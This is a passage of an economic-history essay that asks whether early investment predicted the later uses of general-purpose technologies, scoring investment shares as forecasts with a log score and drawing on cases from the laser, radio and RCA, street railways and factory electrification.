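# How well early investment predicts where a general-purpose technology ends up mattering

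## What would it mean for investment to predict a technology's importance?

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention in those sectors. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence. These technologies attract large investments while their main uses are still unsettled. The investment can be physical capital, venture funding, share purchases, or public research and procurement. The historical question is whether this money went to the uses that later dominated. The answer matters now because companies are spending heavily on AI, and people who worry about its safety, or about who will hold power because of it, might hope to learn from that spending which AI systems will matter most.

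### Which technologies qualify

The definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose paper on "engines of growth" circulated from 1992 and was published in 1995. Their definition has three properties. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared electrification with information technology, restate two of them as pervasiveness (the technology should spread to most sectors) and improvement (it should get better over time, and so keep lowering costs). The third is innovational complementarity, which means that advances in the core technology make research more productive in the sectors that use it. For example, factory owners saved some energy by replacing steam engines with electric motors, but the larger gains came when engineers designed better factories around electric power.

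Innovational complementarity also makes a technology's uses hard to forecast, because many of them depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb with the dynamo (an electrical generator). The bulb made workplaces more productive until nearly everyone had one, and then it stopped contributing directly to growth, while the dynamo kept prompting new products and new ways of organising work. They conclude that generative AI resembles the dynamo.

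Economists disagree about how many technologies count as general-purpose. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen, from the domestication of plants to the internet, that includes the three-masted sailing ship. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the discipline of chemical engineering. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worried that earlier lists of this sort showed the concept "getting out of hand", and stricter scholars accept only steam, electricity and, with some doubt, information technology. The economic historian Alexander Field questioned the whole category because the cotton gin had large effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has hardly any effect despite its many uses. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and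 Controversy*, reply that the pen doesn't qualify because a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes.

Researchers have disagreed about whether even electricity counts as a general-purpose technology. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas argued in 2004 that it does not, because later patents citing electrical patents came from a narrower range of fields than those citing chemical ones. A test that excludes electricity is probably a poor one, and Bekar and colleagues object that the inventor of a household appliance seldom cites electricity, however much the appliance depends on it. Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, used measures taken from patents of the period itself, 1860 to 1930, instead of later citations, and found that electricity qualified.

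Whether the definition should include economic effects matters more. Some economists reserve the term for technologies with a long-lasting impact on the whole economy. Under that definition, every general-purpose technology is already a success, so asking whether investors foresaw its importance is partly circular. Bekar and colleagues instead define the class by technical traits, so it can include the laser, which astronomers, shops and hospitals all use but which caused no economic upheaval. Their definition is better for studying prediction because a technology can meet it without having a large economic effect.

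### Four predictions

Someone who invests in a new technology may be predicting which technology will matter, for which uses, when, or to whose benefit. Early economic models did not separate these predictions. Bekar and colleagues point out that the models assumed everyone recognises a general-purpose technology on arrival and can foresee its value over its whole life. In practice, observers saw the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early, but the computer and the internet began with specific purposes and spread further than people expected. People who recognise an important technology may still not foresee its uses, a difficulty central to the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's account of innovation.

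An investor can be right on one of these and badly wrong on another. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a compact case by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose that the "new economy" of the late 1990s makes up 5 per cent of output, and that after 1995 its productivity growth jumps from 5 to 15 per cent a year at no cost. Society then gains about $75 billion a year at first. If the entrepreneurs could keep 90 per cent of the gain, their firms would plausibly be worth $6 trillion more, which is close to how much such firms did rise in value between 1995 and 2000. But Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the gains from their innovations. Shareholders could be correct about the technology and still pay far too much, because most of the benefit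 was going to customers. (His figure is an average over half a century and nearly the whole economy, so it doesn't rule out a few firms that keep much more.)

Investors can misjudge timing in the same way. David and Wright found that American manufacturers' output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. They attributed much of the surge to electrification. An investor convinced in 1890 that electric power would transform factories would have been right, but would have had to wait about thirty years for it to happen.

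### Measuring the money

Physical capital, such as miles of track, generators and data centres, leaves the most solid record. But much of it is infrastructure that serves many uses at once, and nobody can assign a power station to one use on the day it opens. Venture capital data have the same problem. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, AI firms in infrastructure and hosting raised $109.3 billion in 2025, against $149.4 billion for AI firms in all other industries. So about 42 per cent of the money gave no indication of what people would use AI for.

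Venture capital, the money specialised funds invest in young companies, is easier to sort by use because a start-up usually has a stated line of business. But it covers an unrepresentative sample of activity. Lerner and Nanda, in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, warn that only a "very narrow band" of innovations suits these funds, and that a small number of investors steer much of the money. The amount invested is also a poor guide to its effect. Kortum and Lerner, in *Does Venture Capital Spur Innovation?*, estimated that venture capital came to less than 3 per cent of research and development spending but accounted for about 15 per cent of industrial innovations. Deals can still be hard to sort. The OECD notes that some of its groupings of AI deals overlap, that some deals fit none of them, and that the groups do not add up to the total. Calculating investment shares, meaning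 the fraction of early investment that went to each use, requires categories that add up to the total.

Share prices are plentiful and go back a long way, but they reflect the profit that buyers expect rather than use or social value. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blamed the 1990s bubble on a mistake like that of an alchemist who learns to make gold and forgets that its price will then fall. Government budgets list the purpose for which an agency requested money, but the work may end up serving a different one.

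All these measures leave out most of what users spend to make a technology useful, such as retraining staff or rebuilding a factory. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* describes a broader framework, published with the European Commission in 2025, that adds skills, data, hardware and organisational capital to research spending. Its totals are modelled. As the OECD's *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* explains, statisticians multiply national accounts data by estimates of "AI intensity" drawn from patents, academic programmes and workforce figures, so any error in those estimates carries into the shares.

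### Measuring what mattered

Outcomes are also hard to measure. The simplest measure is the share of electricity, computing time or traffic that goes to each purpose. It can be compared directly with investment shares, but it counts a kilowatt-hour used in an operating theatre the same as one used in an advertising sign.

Productivity is a closer measure of value, though gains often arrive late and sometimes hardly show. The IMF (2025) explains that steam-powered sectors were at first too small a part of the economy to affect national figures. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared electricity use in manufacturing across the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity boost from its spread. American productivity nonetheless surged in the 1920s, which probably required more than electricity.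 David and Wright also stress changes in the American labour market at the time. Rankings of technologies also depend on the measure used. Jovanovic and Rousseau judged electrification the more widely adopted technology and information technology the more revolutionary.

Profit is visible in company accounts, but if Nordhaus is right, it is only a tiny part of a technology's benefit to society. It is therefore useful for judging which investors did well, but for little else.

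The data are worst for political and military power. Bekar and colleagues describe how the three-masted sailing ship carried freight, messages and explorers, served as a warship, and made possible the Atlantic slave trade and European colonial rule on several continents. The conquest of the Americas would not show up in any series on freight revenues or output per worker. Such effects matter most to anyone concerned with power concentration (the gathering of economic, political or military control in few hands), but historians have to judge them case by case.

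### Scoring investment as a forecast

For uses, at least, a fairly exact test is possible. Choose an early date, list the uses, and work out the share of investment that went to each. Then choose a date years later and work out each use's share of some outcome, such as output or revenue. Treat the early shares as if they were a forecast of the later ones, and give the forecast a log score:

S = −Σ y ln p

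Here p is a use's share of early investment, y is its share of the outcome, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the uses. A lower score means a better forecast. The benchmark is an even split, which is what someone would forecast if they knew only the list of uses. With n uses, an even split scores ln n whatever the outcome, or about 0.69 for two uses.

Take two uses, A and B, and suppose that A received 80 per cent of early investment. The numbers are invented.

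| Later outcome (A / B) | Score of early investment | Score of an even split | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 30 / 70 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

If A ends with 70 per cent, the sum is −(0.7 × ln 0.8 + 0.3 × ln 0.2), or 0.64, and the investors beat the even split. If B overtakes A, they do much worse than someone who knew nothing and split the money evenly. In the middle row, investors picked the larger use but still did worse than the even split, because they had bet on it too heavily. With an 80/20 division of the money, A has to end with more than about 66 per cent for early investment to beat an even split.

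The method has a precedent in the work of the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil. Tilanus and Theil (1965), in *The Information Approach to the Evaluation of Input-Output Forecasts*, used an industry's mix of inputs in one year as a forecast of its mix in a later year, with Dutch tables for 1948 to 1957. Theil and Mnookin (1965), in *The Information Value of Demand Equations and Predictions*, did the same with household spending. Their measure, "information inaccuracy", is Σ y ln(y/p). It equals S minus the best possible score, so it ranks rival forecasts of one outcome in the same order as S. In the household study, forecasting that Dutch households would divide their spending among four groups of goods as they had the year before gave an average inaccuracy of about 0.0005. From 1939 to 1948, a period that spans the war, the inaccuracy was 0.006. In the invented case where B overtakes A, it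 is 0.58.

If a use received no early money and later became important, the score is infinite, because the logarithm of zero has no finite value. Uribe, de Leeuw and Theil (1965) had this problem in *The Information Approach to the Prediction of Interregional Trade Flows*, because Japan bought nothing from one group of European countries in 1938 but bought from them later. They merged Japan into the rest of the world. That is reasonable for trade statistics, but in the history of technology a merger would hide the unfunded use, which may be the most important finding. It's better to report such a use separately and score the rest.

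A deeper objection is that investors were not trying to forecast shares of use. A railway costs more to build than a telegraph line, so a financier may put most of the money into the railway while expecting the telegraph to matter more. A bad score therefore shows that investment was a poor guide, but it doesn't prove that investors were poor judges. Someone deciding how far to rely on spending data needs to know only how good a guide it is.

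### Two traps

Histories of general-purpose technologies mostly cover the ones that succeeded. Bekar and colleagues observe that hydrogen fuel cells had many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread through the economy, so they rarely appear in these histories alongside steam and electricity. Suppose investors back ten technologies heavily and two succeed. A historian who studies only those two will find that heavy investment preceded success both times, even though only one in five of the heavily backed technologies succeeded. Comparing uses within a single technology reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it, because abandoned uses also drop out of the record.

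The other trap is sorting early spending by the uses that later succeeded. This will usually make investors look wiser than they were, because the list of uses already reflects part of the outcome. Petralia notes that whenever the US patent office creates or redefines a class of technology, it reclassifies all existing patents to match. As a result, 0.7 per cent of the American patents of 1850 now fall under "Computers and Communications", a heading that no one in 1850 would have understood. If investment records were reclassified in the same way, people who bought telegraph shares would count as early backers of computing.

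The remedy is to sort the money by the purposes people named at the time, with separate categories for infrastructure and anything unclear. This leaves less evidence to score. For example, setting infrastructure aside would remove more than two-fifths of the money in the OECD's venture figures for 2025.

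## Why are the main uses of a new technology hard to foresee?

Classifying early investment by its stated purpose helps a forecaster only if people at the time had some idea of how the technology would be used. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg argued that they usually had very little idea. He set aside the many inventions that fail and asked why people misjudge the ones that succeed, even after engineers have shown that they work.

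### Rosenberg's argument

Rosenberg thought that new uncertainties, mostly economic ones, appear once an invention reaches the market. He was arguing against the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that the first entrepreneur to market an invention settles the large uncertainties and that later firms only have to imitate.

New technologies arrive in a primitive form, and their uses depend on how much they improve. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed just over one. Within a year British engineers were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, nearly forty times less than the committee had estimated. Early forecasts for the computer failed similarly. Rosenberg adds that, according to business surveys, about 80 per cent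 of research and development spending goes to improving existing products. If so, much of the development that determines a technology's uses happens after it reaches the market.

Many uses need complementary inventions, so an investor may have to foresee two inventions and how they will fit together. People also tend to picture a new technology as a supplement to an old one. Inventors often set out to solve one narrow problem, and their solution turns out to work in industries they know little about. A use also has to be profitable. Concorde was a technical success, but it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

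Rosenberg concluded that "ignorance" might be a better word than "uncertainty", because investors can't assign even rough probabilities to a technology's possible uses. If that were generally true, forecasts based on each use's share of early investment should on average be no more accurate than forecasts that give every use an equal share. His examples of the laser, the telephone and the radio support a weaker claim than this.

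### The laser

Charles Townes, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work behind the laser, recalled that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent it, saying that light waves had never mattered to communications. Yet Rosenberg thought the laser's effect on telecommunications was perhaps its most profound. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the cables laid in the early 1990s, which sent laser light through glass fibre, could carry nearly 1.5 million.

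The lawyers' refusal did not last long. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) dates Townes's first notes on the idea to September 1957 and reports that AT&T had applied for a patent by August 1958. PatentYogi gives the patent's title as "Masers and maser communications system" (a maser is the laser's microwave predecessor). Other people had also foreseen the use in communication. In November 1957 Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, listed possible uses that included communication, radar and chemistry. Rudolf Kompfner, who ran radio research at Bell Labs, expected optical communication to be the next step in his field. *Communications on 450,000,000 MC* (Collins and Nelson, 1961) told radio hobbyists that people would be able to use light as they already used radio waves.

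These people lacked a good way to carry the light. In a 1962 magazine advertisement, *Exploring the possibilities in Coherent Light*, Bell Labs asked whether engineers might send it through "protecting pipes". Optical fibre existed by then, but not in a form that could carry telephone calls, and the first transatlantic fibre cable did not open until 1988. So experts got the use right about thirty years early. An investor who relied on them would have been right about what the laser was for but would not have known when it would make money.

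*The Discovery of the Laser*, by Hecht, recounts that Gould's employer asked the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency for $300,000 in 1959 and received $999,000, before anyone had built a working laser. Bromberg attributes the agency's interest partly to the possibility of beam weapons. In her account, the uses that attracted the laser's first backers included scientific instruments, communications, radar and missile defence, but not compact discs, office printers or eye surgery, all of which Rosenberg could list by 1996.

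### The telephone and the radio

According to Rosenberg, the telegraph company Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent for $100,000. Bell had titled the patent "Improvements in Telegraphy", and people at first thought of the telephone as a business instrument for short, specific messages. The story illustrates how people can see a new technology as an extension of an old one, but the evidence is thin. A patent's title is a poor guide to its inventor's hopes. In 1879 Western Union was willing to leave the telephone field if Bell would keep out of the telegraph, so it must have entered the telephone business soon after declining the patent.

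Radio is a stronger case because company accounts show where the money went. The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies that needed to send private messages where wires could not go. He did not think of broadcasting to the public. Large companies invested on the same assumption. The magazine Radio Broadcast described the early radio work of AT&T, General Electric and Westinghouse as aimed almost entirely at transoceanic and marine business.

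The Radio Corporation of America, or RCA, began in October 1919, after US Navy officials asked General Electric to help create an American-owned radio company that could compete with foreign cables. RCA's *Annual Report of the Directors* (1922) describes a transmitting station on Long Island with twelve planned units, each with an antenna nearly a mile and a half long. President Harding opened the first unit in November 1921. Home entertainment appears in the report only as the last item in a list of the sales department's customers. Two years later, RCA's *Annual Report of the Directors* (1924) showed a different business:

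| RCA's gross operating income | 1921 | 1922 | 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of radio equipment | 35% | 76% | 85% |
| Transoceanic messages | 51% | 20% | 12% |
| Marine service | 13% | 4% | 3% |
| Total, $ million | 4.2 | 14.8 | 26.4 |

Some of the equipment went to governments and other commercial buyers, but the directors credited the 1923 sales to public interest in broadcasting. Income from the message business was still growing, but broadcasting had outgrown it within two years.

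At least one person in the industry anticipated radio broadcasting to the home. David Sarnoff, then a manager at Marconi's American company, proposed a "Radio Music Box" that would bring listeners concerts, lectures and baseball scores. According to PBS's *About Sarnoff*, he sent the idea to his superior Edward Nally in November 1916, and Nally quickly rejected it. But according to the history site earlyradiohistory.us, a short memo of that date mentions a "music box scheme", while the detailed proposal may date only from January 1920. The inventor Lee de Forest was already broadcasting from the Bronx in 1916, which probably gave Sarnoff the idea. If so, Sarnoff recognized a use that already existed on a small scale rather than predicting a new one.

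### How far the anecdotes carry

Rosenberg called his evidence "anecdotal", though he added that he had deliberately included many of the century's most important innovations. In the discussion published with his paper, the economist Luc Soete asked whether historians are drawn to certain technologies because their effects were surprising. He wanted a fuller list of major technologies before drawing any general conclusion. He also doubted that uncertainty is equally great in every field, since drug research often proceeds by trial and error while chip designers follow a fairly straightforward path of miniaturisation.

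Selection can also happen within a single case, as it did with the laser. Bell Labs employed lawyers who saw no connection between light and telephones, but it also employed Kompfner, who saw one. Anyone collecting failed predictions will quote the lawyers. But Bell Labs paid for several laser projects, so its spending predicted the laser's uses better than the anecdote suggests. Those funding decisions are more relevant than the lawyers' opinion to whether investment predicts uses.

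Rosenberg's cases show that well-informed people with money at stake can miss a technology's main use, as the radio companies did, but they can't show how often this happens. His claim of near-total ignorance looks too strong for the laser, since Gould and Kompfner clearly had better-than-random ideas about its uses.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, the other discussant, agreed more with Rosenberg. He compared technology to biological evolution, where nobody can predict which mutations will appear or which will survive. Biologists can still predict that some things won't survive, such as a 300-pound insect. An investor might likewise rule out some uses without being able to pick the winner. That would be useful, but even a negative prediction that seems safe can be wrong, as the one by the Academy's committee on gas turbines was.

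### Scattered knowledge

Rosenberg attributes the problem mostly to limited imagination and missing technology. *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan 2012) gives an economic explanation that would apply even if everyone were rational and knew their own business perfectly. Inventors know what their inventions can do, and people in other industries know what they need, but neither group knows much about the other. They lack what Bresnahan calls "entrepreneurial knowledge", which is one firm's knowledge of the needs and possibilities of other firms and industries.

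Suppose that a firm is considering invention A, which would be worth more in combination with a second invention, B, that someone in another industry might make. In slightly simplified notation, the firm's expected return is

V(A) − r + s × k × V(A,B)

Here V(A) is what A earns alone, r is the cost of inventing it, and V(A,B) is the extra value of combining it with B. The firm would get a share s of that extra value, and it assigns probability k to finding a suitable B. As an invented example, suppose A costs 10, earns 8 alone and would add 20 in combination, half of which would go to the firm. The firm will invest only if k is above 0.2. If it has never heard of the other industry's problem, k is zero and it won't invest. Stronger patents would not help, because they raise s, which is multiplied by zero.

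Once either invention is on sale, people in the other industry can judge whether it suits them. Bresnahan calls this "market knowledge". It leads to what he calls inversion, in which a less valuable use comes first because its users happen to understand the technology well enough to pay for it. Their purchases show others what the technology can do, and more valuable uses follow. A forecaster who ranked uses by early investment would then place the less valuable use above the more valuable ones.

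A weakness of the theory is that nobody can observe k, so a historian could explain any late use by saying k must have been low. Bresnahan limits this danger by examining what firms knew at the time and counting only knowledge specific enough to guide an investment, which excludes a general belief that computers would be useful for everything. Although business computing, the personal computer and the commercial internet began with lesser uses, his examples also include the first computers, the minicomputer and the smartphone, for which an innovator could see a valuable use from the start.

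### Exaptation

Some later uses require little new invention, only someone who notices that an existing feature can serve another purpose. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term "exaptation" in 1982 for a similar process in biology. Feathers, the standard example, probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. Mokyr applies the term to technology.

Medicine has many examples of unforeseen uses. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions, and Rosenberg counts more than twenty later uses, including high blood pressure and alcoholism. The first significant use of optical fibre, in the early 1960s, was to let doctors see inside the digestive tract. Fibre is only a partial example, because engineers had to improve it a great deal before it could carry telephone calls.

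Exaptation, in which a feature developed for one purpose is later used for another, makes it hard to judge how well investment predicts a technology's uses. Early money pays for the feature, but the records assign all of it to the original purpose, so the later use appears to have received nothing even though it could not have existed without that spending. The comparison with biology is limited because inventors usually have a goal, whereas mutations are random. Mokyr reads Rosenberg as implying that the correlation between what people need and what inventors produce is low but not zero.

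### Private return and social importance

Even an investor who foresaw every use correctly might put money into a minor one, because investors care about how much of the benefit they can keep and how soon they get it. If a use will produce a benefit B after t years, and the investor keeps a share s and discounts the future at a yearly rate d, the use is worth sB/(1 + d)^t to them today.

An investor might have to choose between a minor use that will produce $10 million of benefit in three years and a major use that will produce $1 billion in thirty years. In this example, the investor can keep half the benefit of the minor use but only 2.2 per cent of the benefit of the major one, which is Nordhaus's average. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the minor use is worth about $3.8 million to the investor and the major use about $1.3 million, so the investor rationally picks the use with a hundredth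 of the benefit. The choice in this example depends on both the delay and the small share, because the major use would be worth more if the investor could keep half of the $1 billion or if the benefit arrived in three years.

Soete hypothesised that high real interest rates in the 1980s pushed companies towards research with quick returns. He cited the German chemical company Hoechst, which cut strategic research from 75 to 25 per cent of its total research. Increased competition could have had the same effect.

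Private returns may also explain part of why early investment in radio went to messages rather than broadcasting. A company that sends a telegram can charge the sender, but a 1920s broadcaster had no way to charge each listener. Sarnoff's solution was to sell receivers at about $75 each, and RCA's directors justified spending on stations the same way. An RCA committee later looked for a way to finance broadcasting without advertising and found none. So an investor in 1915 could have expected people to enjoy broadcasts and still sensibly put money into ship-to-shore messages.

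### When investors saw the use, or caught up with it

Foresight sometimes depends on knowing how far a technology will improve. American firms first thought of the video recorder as equipment for television stations, but according to Rosenberg some developers in the United States and Japan saw that households would be a much larger market. The American pioneers, RCA and Ampex, gave up before they had a usable product. Sony and Matsushita continued because their manufacturing experience made them confident they could cut the cost enough. Investors with such engineering knowledge can foresee uses better than Rosenberg's general argument implies.

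Investors can also change their minds. RCA's *25 Years of Radio Progress* (1944) dates the company's first broadcasting station to December 1921, a month after Harding opened the Long Island transmitter, and its national sales network for home receivers to 1922. Companies had by then been selling wireless services for about two decades, so Rosenberg was right that uncertainty can last long after the first sale. But once households began buying sets, RCA responded within months. The date of an investment therefore matters a great deal. In 1919, investment was a poor guide to what radio would be for, but by 1922 it was a much better one.

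Rosenberg recommended committing money in stages and keeping several alternatives open, which is easier for some investments than for others. A company can redirect its sales staff in a few months, but a transoceanic antenna has few uses besides sending messages across an ocean. According to The Talking Machine World's *Radio Corporation Doubles Gross Income During 1924* (1925), RCA's gross income doubled to $54.8 million in 1924. RCA's physical capital showed little sign of this broadcasting boom. Its plant and equipment grew only from $12.4 million to $12.9 million, because partners such as General Electric manufactured the receivers.

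## Did early electrical investment point to the uses that came to matter?

The evidence on radio came mostly from one company's accounts. Electricity allows a fuller test because economists have estimated what whole industries spent on it over several decades. The best figures cover American street railways (streetcars and the big cities' elevated and underground lines) and the companies that sold electric light and power. In the 1890s street railways received most of the money. Over the next half-century they shrank, while electric power spread through factories and homes.

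### Where the money went

In *Appendices and Index to "Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities"*, Ulmer (1960) estimated the two industries' spending on construction and equipment, excluding land. When a street railway also sold electricity to the public, he counted its spending on that business under electric power.

| | 1890 | 1896 | 1902 | 1907 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
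| Street railways, $ million | 38.5 | 99.9 | 126.1 | 199.5 | 78.8 |
| Electric light and power, $ million | 14.5 | 20.8 | 76.1 | 125.0 | 203.9 |
| Street railways' share | 73% | 83% | 62% | 61% | 28% |

The 1907 figures cover the calendar year, and the others cover the year to the end of June. The street railway figure for 1890 also includes lines that used horses, cables or steam, and Ulmer's weights imply that these made up about four-tenths of it. Without those lines, street railways' share in 1890 would be about 61 per cent.

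In *Résumé and Prospect*, Ulmer (1960) attributes such a rush of money to a "vacuum effect". The first companies in a new industry can serve only a small part of the market, so profits are high and imitators hurry in. For a time the industry grows faster than anything that could sustain it in the long run, such as the growth of cities. Street railways could also take over routes and passengers from horse-drawn lines, whereas electric power companies had to build up most of their market. In the 1890s the power companies' yearly output was worth 31 cents per American, or 0.07 per cent of gross national product. The pattern resembles Bresnahan's inversion, in which the first use to attract money is the one whose buyers already understand what they are getting.

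Street railway capital peaked around 1916 at nearly $4 billion, in 1929 prices and after allowing for wear. By 1950 it had fallen to about $770 million, mainly because buses and private cars took the streetcars' passengers. About $413 million of the fall came from the sale of lines in New York and Chicago to public authorities, since Ulmer's figures cover only private companies. The actual decline in streetcars was therefore somewhat smaller. Over the same years, the plant of private electricity companies grew from $3.2 billion to $8.8 billion.

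### Scoring the forecasts

With the log score, in which lower is better, each year's shares can serve as a forecast of a later year's.

| Forecast from | Outcome in | Score | Even split | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 1896 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 1896 | 1902 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 1902 | 1907 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 1907 | 1913 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 1896 | 1913 | 1.32 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

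For the last row, the sum is −(0.279 × ln 0.827 + 0.721 × ln 0.173), or 1.32, which is far worse than an even split would give.

The 1902 shares predicted 1907 almost perfectly, but they beat an even split by only about 0.03, because a division of 61 to 39 is fairly even. The 1896 shares gave street railways 83 per cent, which was too high even for 1902, when street railways still led, so they predicted that year less accurately than an even split did. Spending shares therefore predicted well only while the balance between the industries was stable.

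The shares were also not a reliable guide to when a change would come. A forecaster who assumed that each change in share would repeat in the next period would have scored 1.04 for 1902, 0.74 for 1907 and 0.81 for 1913. The first two scores are worse than those from assuming no change, and the third is barely better.

These results rest on rough estimates. Ulmer's 1896 figure for street railways, for instance, starts from company reports in only Connecticut, Massachusetts and New York. But any street railway share above one half is a less accurate forecast of 1913 than an even split. The conclusion would change only if Ulmer had overestimated street railway spending nearly fivefold relative to spending on electric power.

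The choice of years matters more. Ulmer's yearly estimates for this period are partly interpolated, and when he tried a similar method on electric power data for 1921 to 1932, its results differed from the true yearly figures by 16 per cent on average. His series for calendar years puts street railways' share in 1913 at 40 per cent instead of 28, which lowers the worst score from 1.32 to 1.12. Totals for whole decades are more reliable. Street railways received 77 per cent of the two industries' spending in the 1890s and 16 per cent in the 1920s, and using the 1890s split to forecast the 1920s split gives a score of 1.26.

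### Is later spending a fair measure of importance?

The drop in street railways' share of spending by 1913 partly reflects a network nearing completion. American companies laid about 1,670 miles of new track in 1907 and 975 in 1913, but passengers kept using the existing track. In Ulmer's account, street railway output did not start to fall until about the mid-1920s. The score for 1913 therefore makes the 1896 forecast look worse than a count of passengers would have.

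The shift from street railways to electric power was large in output as well as in spending, though it came later in output. Ulmer estimated that street railways used about $6 of capital for each dollar of yearly output in the 1890s, and electric power companies about $15. By 1950 both figures had fallen to about $2. Dividing his capital figures by these rounded ratios gives street railways roughly nine-tenths of the two industries' combined output in the mid-1890s and less than a tenth in 1950.

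The lag between a fall in investment and a fall in output may be useful to a forecaster. Street railway spending fell by more than half between 1907 and 1909, about fifteen years before output began to fall. At the time, however, the drop was weak evidence of coming decline, because spending could also have fallen that much in a mature industry with a secure future.

Another difficulty is that much of the street railway money bought track, bridges and car sheds, which count as electrical capital only because electric cars used them. In Ulmer's index of construction costs, equipment has about a fifth of the weight for street railways and half for electric power. If those weights roughly match the spending, street railways' share of equipment alone is 66 per cent in 1896 and 13 per cent in 1913. The 1896 forecast then scores 0.98, which is better than 1.32 but still much worse than an even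 split.

The comparison also leaves out electrical plant that users bought for themselves. Hotels and factories often had their own generators, as did the railways. Figures from the US Geological Survey, which Ulmer reproduces, show who owned the country's generating capacity:

| Owner | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity companies, private and public | 47% | 44% | 55% |
| Electric railways | 36% | 26% | 16% |
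| Factories, hotels and other users | 17% | 30% | 30% |

Capacity is a stock of equipment in place, so it doesn't fall just because a network is complete, and these figures exclude track. The 1900 division scores 1.10 as a forecast of the 1920 division, the same as an even three-way split. This is better than the result from spending, but early investment still gave no useful information about the later shares. Most of the error came from the last row, the owners left out of the spending series. Their share grew most in the first decade, and many of them were manufacturers.

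### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

Figures in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* show that manufacturers adopted electric motors slowly at first and then very quickly.

| | 1889 | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories, thousand horsepower | 16 | 475 | 4,582 | 15,612 | 33,844 |
| Share of all power for driving machinery | 0.3% | 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |

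Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned steel or iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power from these "line shafts" to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. The shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were working. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

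At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. Electricity was a convenient way to bring power from a distant waterfall, and it required no other changes inside the mill.

The next step was "group drive", in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. In 1893 a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for proposals to bring in power from a nearby river. Two manufacturers offered large motors to turn conventional line shafts. A General Electric salesman, S. B. Paine, offered seventeen 65-horsepower motors, each driving its own group of machines and mounted on the ceiling to save floor space. The mill accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive. Group drive also meant that architects no longer had to design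 factories around a long shaft. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that belts and shafts could hardly have powered.

Finally, with "unit drive", each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. This was expensive because a motor for a group could be sized for the group's average load, while separate motors each had to handle their own machine's peak. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same machines, so the horsepower figures for the 1920s somewhat exaggerate how much more work motors were doing. The energy savings alone did not justify the cost, because energy was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product.

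The larger gains came from what factories could do without shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order in which work moved through the plant. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been, and the rooms were lighter and cleaner. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, wrote that manufacturers often reported output gains of 20 or 30 per cent with the same machines, workers and floor space. These were estimates by firms that had already chosen electric drive, so they are probably high. Still, the reports show that manufacturers had found the main benefit of factory electrification when motors supplied only about a twentieth of factory power.

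### Why the gains came in the 1920s

If engineers knew this in 1901, it is odd that American manufacturing as a whole showed so little sign of it for another two decades. By the index Devine uses, manufacturers' output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then recovered about half the loss in the next ten years. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in 1990 by comparing the dynamo with the computer, which was also spreading rapidly while productivity growth stayed low.

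In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute much of the delay to old factories. A building designed around shafts and a steam engine still worked, and its owner would have lost money by scrapping it early, so many owners added a few motors to the equipment they had. Many firms got single-storey buildings laid out for unit drive only when they invested heavily in new plant in the 1920s.

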